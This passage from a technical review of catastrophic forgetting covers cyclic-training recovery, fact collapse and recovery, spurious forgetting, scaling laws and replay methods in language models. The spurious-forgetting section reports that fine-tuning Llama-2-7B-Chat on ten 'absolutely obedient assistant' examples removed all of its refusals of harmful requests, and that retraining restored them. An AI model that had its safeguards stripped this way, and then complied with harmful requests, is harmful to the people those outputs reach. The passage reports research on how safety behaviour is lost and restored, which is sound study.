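In the stability gap, old images or a penalty tied to the old network can help performance recover. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that a model's performance on a document recovered during training that included neither that document nor any penalty. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten gradient steps for each. They then repeated the sequence four more times, and after each article they measured the model's loss on all 100.

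During the first cycle, the loss on document 1 rose as the model moved on to other documents. In the second cycle it rose again, but only until about document 60. It then began to fall, and by the time document 1 came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since its last visit. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. They measure it with a recovery score:

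recovery = (L_peak − L_before) / (L_peak − L_after)

L_after is the loss just after training on a document, L_peak is the highest loss before the document returns, and L_before is the loss just before it returns. If the loss were 0.5 after training, rose to 2.0, and fell to 1.1 just before the document returned, the score would be 0.9/1.5, or 60%. Someone who tested this model only at the peak would conclude that it had forgotten the document and would miss the later recovery.

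The recovery depends on the order of the documents. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other 99 articles in every cycle, the loss on document 1 kept rising until the model trained on that document again. The model saw the same articles equally often in both runs, so general improvement at predicting news articles can't explain the recovery.

The effect was weak in the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, much stronger at 410 million and stronger still in larger models, up to 2.8 billion. In versions of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter design trained from random weights, recovery became noticeable only with at least 8 layers and internal vectors of at least 512 numbers. More gradient steps per document strengthened recovery, and longer documents weakened it. These results suggest that recovery requires a model to fit each document closely before moving to the next. Image classifiers showed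 the effect too, but less strongly.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the cycle makes the network treat neighbouring documents as similar. They illustrate this with a toy model in which each task i has a random input x_i. A matrix P, which learns slowly, turns the input into an embedding Px_i. A vector w, which learns fast, has to match it. The loss is:

½ ‖Px_i − w‖²

On each visit to task i, a small update to P moves Px_i towards the current w, and then w jumps to Px_i. When the next task arrives, w is still at Px_i, so the next update pulls Px_{i+1} towards Px_i. Over many cycles, each Px_i moves closer to those of the neighbouring tasks. In a version where every task has its own target, the solutions gradually formed a ring. Training moves w around this ring, so towards the end of each cycle w approaches the solution to task 1 again.

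The language model's weights moved in a similar way. Reduced to three dimensions, the weights of its last layer traced a spiral with one turn per cycle. Training on a document helped the model with the document before it almost as much as with the one after it, so the model had probably learned only that certain documents belong together, not which comes next.

Recovery doesn't require a perfectly regular cycle. When Yang and colleagues trained on 25 documents, fixing only the first and last and shuffling the rest in every cycle, document 1 still recovered somewhat. They also repeated a block of 20 documents, each time following it with 20 to 100 documents that appeared only once. Documents 2 to 20 still recovered before their turn, since each kept the same predecessor.

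The linear theorems give random order a better worst-case bound than a cycle on the error over all tasks, but a cycle can still give lower loss on the next document. Averaged over cycles 2 to 5, the loss of Pythia-1B on the document it was about to train on was 1.03 in fixed order and 1.51 in shuffled order. Fixed order also gave lower loss for the three other model sizes compared.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model doesn't explain why language models recover more than image classifiers. They also acknowledge that the toy model's recovery keeps growing over many cycles, while the language models reached their strongest recovery within two or three.

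### Facts that vanish and come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied a recovery in which the network never saw the old material again, unlike in cyclic training, where documents eventually return. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, using one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 people in set B. The network learned both sets together until it recalled every fact.

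They then trained it only on the biographies of 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% before the network had learned even half of the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as the network learned the rest, then declined slowly without recovering again.

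To explain this, they reproduced it in a much smaller model. Each fact i has a key, which stands for the question, and an answer. The key is:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

The vector μ is the same for all facts, e_i is random and specific to each fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to the common wording of the questions. A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. Normalisation then rescales every hidden state to the same length, and a second layer turns the result into a score for each answer.

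**The collapse.** Training on a new fact changes W₁ in a way that also moves the hidden state of every other fact, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. The random parts hardly overlap, so any two keys overlap by about α. Every old hidden state therefore moves at nearly the same velocity:

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average error signal of the new facts. At the start, the model spreads probability over both halves of the answers, while all the correct new answers lie in one half. The error signals therefore all push probability toward that half, so δ̄ is large. The resulting common shift makes the model choose answers from B's half for every question, including questions about A. When the new answers come from both halves, this shift mostly cancels and no collapse occurs.

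The shift barely changes the differences between old facts. When accuracy on A was lowest, the small model answered only 17% of A's questions correctly, but for 93% of them it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half. The Transformer's figures were 12% and 86%.

**The recovery.** Normalisation keeps every hidden state at a fixed length, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the fact. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part of a new fact's hidden state. Palit and colleagues derive:

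ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The constant d is the number of hidden units. The two γ terms measure how strongly the shared part and the individual part favour the correct new answer over the model's current guess. Only the bracket can change sign. At first γ_shared is positive, because the shift leads to the right half, and γ_individual is negative, because the individual parts still point to wrong answers. Both terms make the shift grow. Once the guesses are in the right half, γ_shared falls to nearly zero, because a shift common to all facts can't distinguish between answers within that half. When the model has learned the new facts one by one, γ_individual becomes positive and the shift starts to shrink. Because the shift also applies to the facts of A, they become readable again as it shrinks.

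The reversal is slow because the model learns what the facts have in common much faster than what is specific to each. With n new facts, a fact's own error reaches its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the common error has weight α. The simulations used 128 new facts and α = 0.5, so the common error had 64 times the weight. Without the normalisation step, the equation reduces to α · γ_shared, so nothing reverses the shift and the model never recovers the old facts.

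Learning new facts also moves each old hidden state slightly in its own direction, because the random parts of the keys overlap a little by chance. Nothing in the equations reverses these movements, so they accumulate as long as the new facts still produce errors. When the small model got a fact of A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact. The output layer also stays somewhat biased towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues froze that layer, accuracy on A after the recovery was 61% instead of 56%.

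### Removing the shift

If one common movement causes the collapse, cancelling it should bring the old facts back. In the small model, removing the shared part of the change to W₁ raised accuracy on A from 17% to 100% at the bottom of the collapse. After about 1,000 steps, the same removal raised it from 55% to 91%, and the remaining 9 points were lost to erosion.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the Transformer's answer scores for each attribute, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They got the same result with a second Transformer that also had the feed-forward layers found in standard language models. Without the correction, this model fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. With the correction, it scored 99% at the point where it had otherwise fallen to 53%.

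Preventing the shift is less useful than these figures suggest, because it does little about the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part at every step of the small model's training, the collapse never happened, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45% of A, against 51% with ordinary training. Replaying a few old facts also did little about the erosion. With 16 of A's 128 facts in every batch, accuracy on the other 112 at the lowest point rose from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%.

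They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real-world facts, such as which company makes a product, and the model recalled 87% of them at the start. In separate runs, they trained it on two kinds of new facts. One kind randomly assigned real employers, cities, countries and languages to invented people. The other named the manufacturers of real but little-known products. None of the new answers began with the same word piece as an old answer.

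No one can isolate a single shared key in a model like this, so the researchers edited the weights instead. They removed the strongest component of the total change in each weight matrix. This component accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
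| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. The edit also made the model forget many of the new facts, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%.

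### When forgetting only goes one way

When OLMo learned facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then declined, as in the small model. When it learned facts about real products, its recall of old facts never recovered. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to the clues in the questions. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, but a product's type hints at its manufacturer. In their account, the shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose the right answer, so training does not remove it. This explanation needs more tests, because the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways too and the result comes from a single model.

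A steady decline in recall doesn't prove erasure. For the products, recall of the old facts fell from 87% to 55% over 400 steps with no sign of recovery, yet the edit restored it to 79%. In the small model, the facts of B declined for a different reason. Their answers lie in the same half as the new ones, so the common shift hardly affects them. The individual changes gradually weaken them, and removing the shift barely helps. Both curves slope downwards, and only an intervention on the network can distinguish the two cases.

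The recovery that Yang and colleagues report requires documents to repeat with stable neighbours, and it disappears when the order is fully shuffled. The recovery that Palit and colleagues report requires shared structure in the questions, new answers from one region and a normalisation step. Without such conditions, there is no reason to expect old performance to return under plain fine-tuning, as De Lange and colleagues' runs on Split MNIST illustrate.

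### Rebuilt or only hidden

The stability gap is weakest as evidence of hidden knowledge when training uses replay, because every batch during the recovery contains old images and the network could be relearning them. Fast recovery would count as savings only if the network improved faster than one that had never learned the old task but received the same stored images. The class averages of Łapacz and colleagues are better evidence, since they show that much of the information is still in the features while the output layer is failing. With EWC or LwF the network sees no old images, but the penalty carries information about the old solution and can move the weights back toward it.

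In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the intervening articles don't include the contents of document 1, so whatever the model recovers before seeing it again must already have been in the weights when forgetting peaked. The knowledge was hidden in that sense, but the model had learned it over repeated earlier visits, and recovery depends on neighbouring documents that the cycle has linked to document 1. The experiment provides little evidence about a document that a model sees only once.

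Palit and colleagues have the strongest case. They trained their networks without old facts, a penalty or repetition, and removing one component of the weight change restored most of the missing answers at once. This directly demonstrates what Junhao Zheng and colleagues called spurious forgetting in 2025, in which a model loses access to knowledge it still stores. Spurious forgetting explains only part of the loss, because the erosion that follows is a real loss of knowledge.

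### Choosing when to score

Testing at a fixed checkpoint can't reliably measure the low point, because its timing depends on the training settings. In Palit and colleagues' Transformer, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point from step 34 to step 100. In each case, it came when the network had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, it came when the network had learned 89% of them, so testing at a fixed level of progress on the new material isn't reliable either.

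Zhou had the same problem with invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The advantage of learned facts over matched ones shrank early in the stream of new facts, then partly rebounded without replay. With widely spaced checkpoints, the smallest advantage appeared at step 250, at 1.1 to 1.5 nats. With closer spacing, it appeared between steps 75 and 125, at about 0.4 nats, so the wider spacing greatly understated the forgetting.

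Infrequent evaluation can miss a temporary drop in accuracy by chance. When De Lange and colleagues evaluated Split CIFAR-10 every 100 steps, they completely missed a fall to zero accuracy on the fourth task in two of five runs. Evaluating at every step takes more computation, but they found that 1,000 test images per task were enough. On Split MNIST, this sample gave an average minimum accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 72.3% for the full test set.

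## Language models: abilities hidden or lost after further training

Palit and colleagues tracked a few hundred facts in OLMo, but most studies of forgetting in language models have to test a wider range of abilities. A general model first learns from an enormous mixture of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set, such as legal questions or examples of how to call a piece of software. Because the model didn't learn its abilities as separate tasks, no one can record its accuracy "just after task 1". Researchers instead score it before and after fine-tuning and treat the drop as forgetting.

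Studies of forgetting in language models use three main kinds of score. Many measure accuracy on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or coding, and some test recall of particular facts. Others measure pretraining loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text like its original training data. All three are zero-shot tests, so a bad score doesn't show whether the ability is lost or only hidden.

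### Facts that the model still stored

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried to distinguish hidden abilities from lost ones. They began with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes through ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. They then trained it on ten refusals that its earlier version had given to harmful requests, and its safety score returned to about 99%. This suggests that the ability to refuse was hidden rather than lost, but ten refusals might also teach a model without any safety training to refuse.

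Their main experiment has better controls. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a language model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of them. The model then learned to answer questions about the same people, which taught it an answer format but no new facts. Finally, it trained on questions about 20,000 new people, which required new facts as well as the format.

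In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at various points, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The training half contained none of the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken during the first 150 steps scored almost 100%, and the copy from the end of the stage scored 96%.

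The retraining in this experiment supplied only the format, whereas Zhou's relearning test in Qwen restated each fact, so the answers must already have been in the weights. The test therefore gives unusually direct evidence of storage, although it requires a large share of the old questions. The model had learned the old facts very thoroughly during 80,000 steps of pretraining, and facts that a model has seen only a few times may not last as well.

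Zheng and colleagues traced the early collapse to the weight updates. At the start of the new task, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights in almost the same space as the training that had taught the answer format, and they conclude that these steps undid that training. Later updates were nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, particularly in the layers closest to the input.

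Their theory shows why such right-angled updates need not destroy anything. Suppose a layer computes Y = WX, and training adds a change ΔW with WᵀΔW = 0. The output changes by ΔY = ΔWX, and

YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0

The change is therefore perpendicular to everything the layer used to produce, and a later layer could in principle separate the two. For a stack of L linear layers, each of which adds its output to its input, the final output can shift by at most:

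Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X₀‖

Here δ limits the size of each layer's weights, ε limits the size of each update, and X₀ is the input. Freezing any half of the layers roughly halves the bound, so the reason to freeze the lower layers in particular is that the measurements found the orthogonal updates there.

### Freezing the lower layers

The remedy is to freeze the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and the lowest layers while the model learns the new task. The table compares this remedy with other methods on the invented biographies. The task vector method subtracts part of the weight change made in the early training steps.

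| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replay of questions generated by the model | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Task vector | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old questions | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing quadrupled accuracy on the old questions without storing any old data. But the recovery test showed that the model still retained about 96% of the facts, more than half of which it could not produce when asked the old questions. Even replaying half of the old questions left a gap of about 15 points.

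Zheng and colleagues also tried freezing on four more realistic problems, and the best number of frozen layers differed each time. After the ten obedience examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 99.8% of harmful requests under plain fine-tuning, 79.6% with three layers frozen, and 1.2% with six. On a sequence of eight tasks that included coding and mathematics, freezing three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. On ten successive batches of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.9%, while freezing six from the start lowered it to 51.5%. They explain that a chat model already knows the format of ordinary instructions, whereas learning new facts in an unfamiliar format requires changing more of the network. Using the method therefore requires some idea of how much of the network must change to learn the new material.

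Kotha and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the prompt is sometimes enough to restore an ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises their explanation as a skew in which task the model infers from the prompt.

### Do larger models forget less?

Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forget less. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put numbers on this for language models. They pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each on between 300,000 and 30 million tokens from one of twelve kinds of text, such as scientific papers or emails, and measured the pretraining loss afterwards. One formula predicted it with an average error of about 0.5%:

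L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. Bethune and colleagues fitted the other letters, which are constants, separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers α is 0.74, so the middle term, which accounts for most of the effect of model size, is about 13 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. In all twelve cases α is larger than β, so the formula predicts less forgetting in larger models even when the fine-tuning data grow in proportion to the model.

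Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found an effect in the same direction in much smaller models, most of them under 50 million parameters. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Training a model of fixed size for longer before fine-tuning made it forget more.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that, under a fixed fine-tuning budget, forgetting across the Pythia models fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the same budget gives a large model far fewer tokens per parameter, so the comparison mixes the effect of model size with that of the amount of training. When the researchers extended the budget, the large models forgot too, and the paper describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent".

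Two studies that measure forgetting with benchmark scores found no clear benefit from model size. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. They tried many training settings and kept those with the best combinations of old and new accuracy. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes, and each model lost a substantial part of its score on older benchmarks when it reached high accuracy in chemistry. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models lost more of their citation ability.

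The measures differ, which could explain part of the conflict. Pretraining loss is averaged over every token of ordinary text, most of which take little reasoning to predict, so a model could lose a skill with hardly any change in loss. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that rising loss corresponded only weakly to falling benchmark scores in Qwen3.5, particularly for reasoning. However, the researchers had to measure loss on substitute text instead of Qwen's own pretraining data, and this may have weakened the link.

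The scaling law also comes from smaller models, all below 1.3 billion parameters, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' smallest model had 3 billion. If the law still held at those sizes, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters would shrink the middle term by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, depending on the kind of text. That effect might be hard to see in benchmark scores, but an unchanged trade-off is still weak support for the idea that scale alone will solve the problem.

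*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) studies a question related to retention: how much early training hampers later learning. In one experiment, small image classifiers trained on random labels and then mostly on correct ones ended up less accurate than classifiers trained on correct labels from the start. This handicap nearly disappeared in wide networks, but networks of every size finished with low accuracy on the random labels they had memorised first. The experiment was a harsh test of retention because every fourth step of the second training phase introduced other random labels.

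They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English. All three sizes learned English less well than models that had started with English. The training data grew with the model, so the larger models had no more spare capacity relative to what they had to learn. This agrees with Marek and colleagues' finding that size helps when it leaves spare capacity.

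### Training settings

Forgetting also depends on the learning rate. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on calling software tools under different settings. The setting with the best score on the new task caused catastrophic forgetting. A lower learning rate with smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the difference on the new task is about one question.

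They propose choosing settings by the sum of two changes:

U = (new-task accuracy after − before) + (old accuracy after − before)

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it trains on its own attempts and is rewarded for correct ones. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities. They attribute this to how far each method moves the model's answers from those of the original, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task. It predicted forgetting very well in a small image experiment (R² = 0.96) and moderately well in language models (R² = 0.71).

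Joshi and colleagues object that supervised fine-tuning can also learn without forgetting if it is tuned for both learning and retention. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, a different supervised setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no damage to older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so careless tuning can't fully explain their result. But a published comparison of two methods or model sizes means little if the researchers chose each setting by new-task accuracy alone.

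### Mixing in a little old text

In the scaling law, mixing in pretraining text multiplies N by (1 + Bp), so it reduces forgetting as a larger model would. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1% of pretraining text (p = 0.01) multiplies N by 6.4, and the middle term falls to about a quarter. The same 1% divides the term by about 28 for mathematics problems, which differ a lot from the pretraining text, but by only 2 for Wikipedia. The fixed term E, about 0.05 nats, remains. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the constant learning rate of fine-tuning, which undoes some of the benefit of the gradual slowdown at the end of pretraining.

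This protection requires little old text. In one run, the model reached its best score on the new text after about 1,800 steps, by which time it had seen roughly 600,000 tokens of old text. The mixture barely affected the loss on the new text, and sometimes improved it when new data were scarce. The old text must be varied, though, because when a long fine-tuning run kept reusing a small stock of pretraining text, the model overfitted to it and forgot more.

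A batch in that run held 32 passages, so at 1% an old passage arrived about once every three steps, whereas in SCoLe classes disappear for whole tasks. The 1% result is therefore better evidence about the effect of continuous light replay than about what a model retains without it. It also concerns average loss. A sample of 600,000 tokens can help a model keep predicting general text well, but it can contain only a small fraction of the facts the model learned in pretraining.

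Outside developers often have no access to a model's pretraining data. Marek and colleagues replace it with text that the model generates itself before fine-tuning. They then minimise:

L = L_new + λ · KL(old model ‖ new model)

The second term compares the two models' predictions on the generated text, and λ sets its weight. With this method, a 205-million-parameter model learned from a collection of mathematical web pages with almost no increase in pretraining loss. Generated text worked about as well as real text.

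Marek and colleagues tried the same approach on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data. The penalty on those passages almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Ordinary next-token training on another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than using no old text. They suggest that the substitute text was itself new material for the model to learn.

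Generated replay did poorly in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, where the model scored only 18.9% on old questions. Nearly half of the generated questions and answers were fabricated, and the method trained the model to treat them as correct. The KL penalty doesn't depend on whether a passage is true, because it only trains the new model to match the old model's predictions.

Replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two small models mainly on English and then taught them Spanish with the KL penalty. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. They cite estimates that a language model can store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Developers increasingly train small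 models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, and these models have the least spare capacity.

### One hundred batches of facts

Most of these experiments involve a single new task, but the memorisation test by Zhang and colleagues has 100. After plain fine-tuning, models retained only 1.2% of the answers. They had learned each task almost perfectly when it arrived, so the low final scores come from forgetting rather than failure to learn.

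They describe the decline with a half-life, the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a batch falls below half its level just after learning. They used three sets of questions: one pairing random symbols, one about invented facts, and one drawn from real question collections.

| | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life, plain fine-tuning | 1 task | 1 task | 2 tasks |
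| Half-life, best single method | 4 tasks | 6 tasks | 11 tasks |
| Half-life, best combination | 19 tasks | 32 tasks | 44 tasks |
| Final accuracy, best single method | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Final accuracy, best combination | 23.2% | 41.8% | 54.8% |

Most of the improvement came from two methods. One was replaying text that the model generated before each new task. In the other, the model learns each task in a small adapter, adds the adapter to its main weights and starts a new one. On the real questions, the gains from using each method alone add up to 13.9 points, but using both together gained 46.9.

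Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with self-generated replay, but no single method here, including replay, kept more than 12.5%. One reason is probably that there was too little replay. The model generated 300 sequences before each task. By the last task of the first two sets, it had 9,900 earlier answers to preserve, so the replay could cover at most 3% of them. Each round of replay also comes from a model that has already forgotten something, and a fact missing from one round is unlikely to reappear in the next.

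The experiment includes no recovery test like the one for the biographies, so it can't show whether the missing answers were hidden or lost. Accuracy on general tests of mathematics and knowledge also fell substantially under every method, including those that kept the most memorised answers. O-LoRA, which assigns successive tasks to separate directions in weight space, preserved more of these general abilities after two of the three sets, although it barely changed how many answers the model remembered. A benchmark therefore has to measure retention of what the stream taught separately from retention of what the model learned before it.

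### Scoring improvement over a stream

A system that accumulates knowledge should get better with experience, which the accuracy matrix isn't designed to measure. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this improvement in six kinds of work, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing strategic games. Each task is a series of problems that share a hidden structure, which a system can discover only by working through them.

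In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices appear in cents for some products and in dollars for others. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. A system that learns the layout early can answer later questions with far fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

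Strong models might do well on such problems without learning anything from the series. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They calculate:

gain = (r_experience − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

Each r is an average reward, and r_max is the highest possible. If a system averages 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 25%. The fresh runs are the baseline, like the networks that skipped a task in Hess and colleagues' experiments.

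The best system in the tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier problems in its input. It gained 25.4%, or about a quarter of the improvement available. The same model with a notepad it had to maintain itself gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained 8.6% and cost the most, about $63 for a full run. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

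All of these systems learned through their input or through stored notes, and their weights stayed fixed. The benchmark also accepts systems that update their weights, but these results provide no evidence about whether such systems would accumulate knowledge or overwrite it. Fixed weights didn't prevent failures that resemble forgetting. Some systems kept mistaken early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Even those with the complete history in their input relied too heavily on the most recent problems and too little on older ones that were still relevant.
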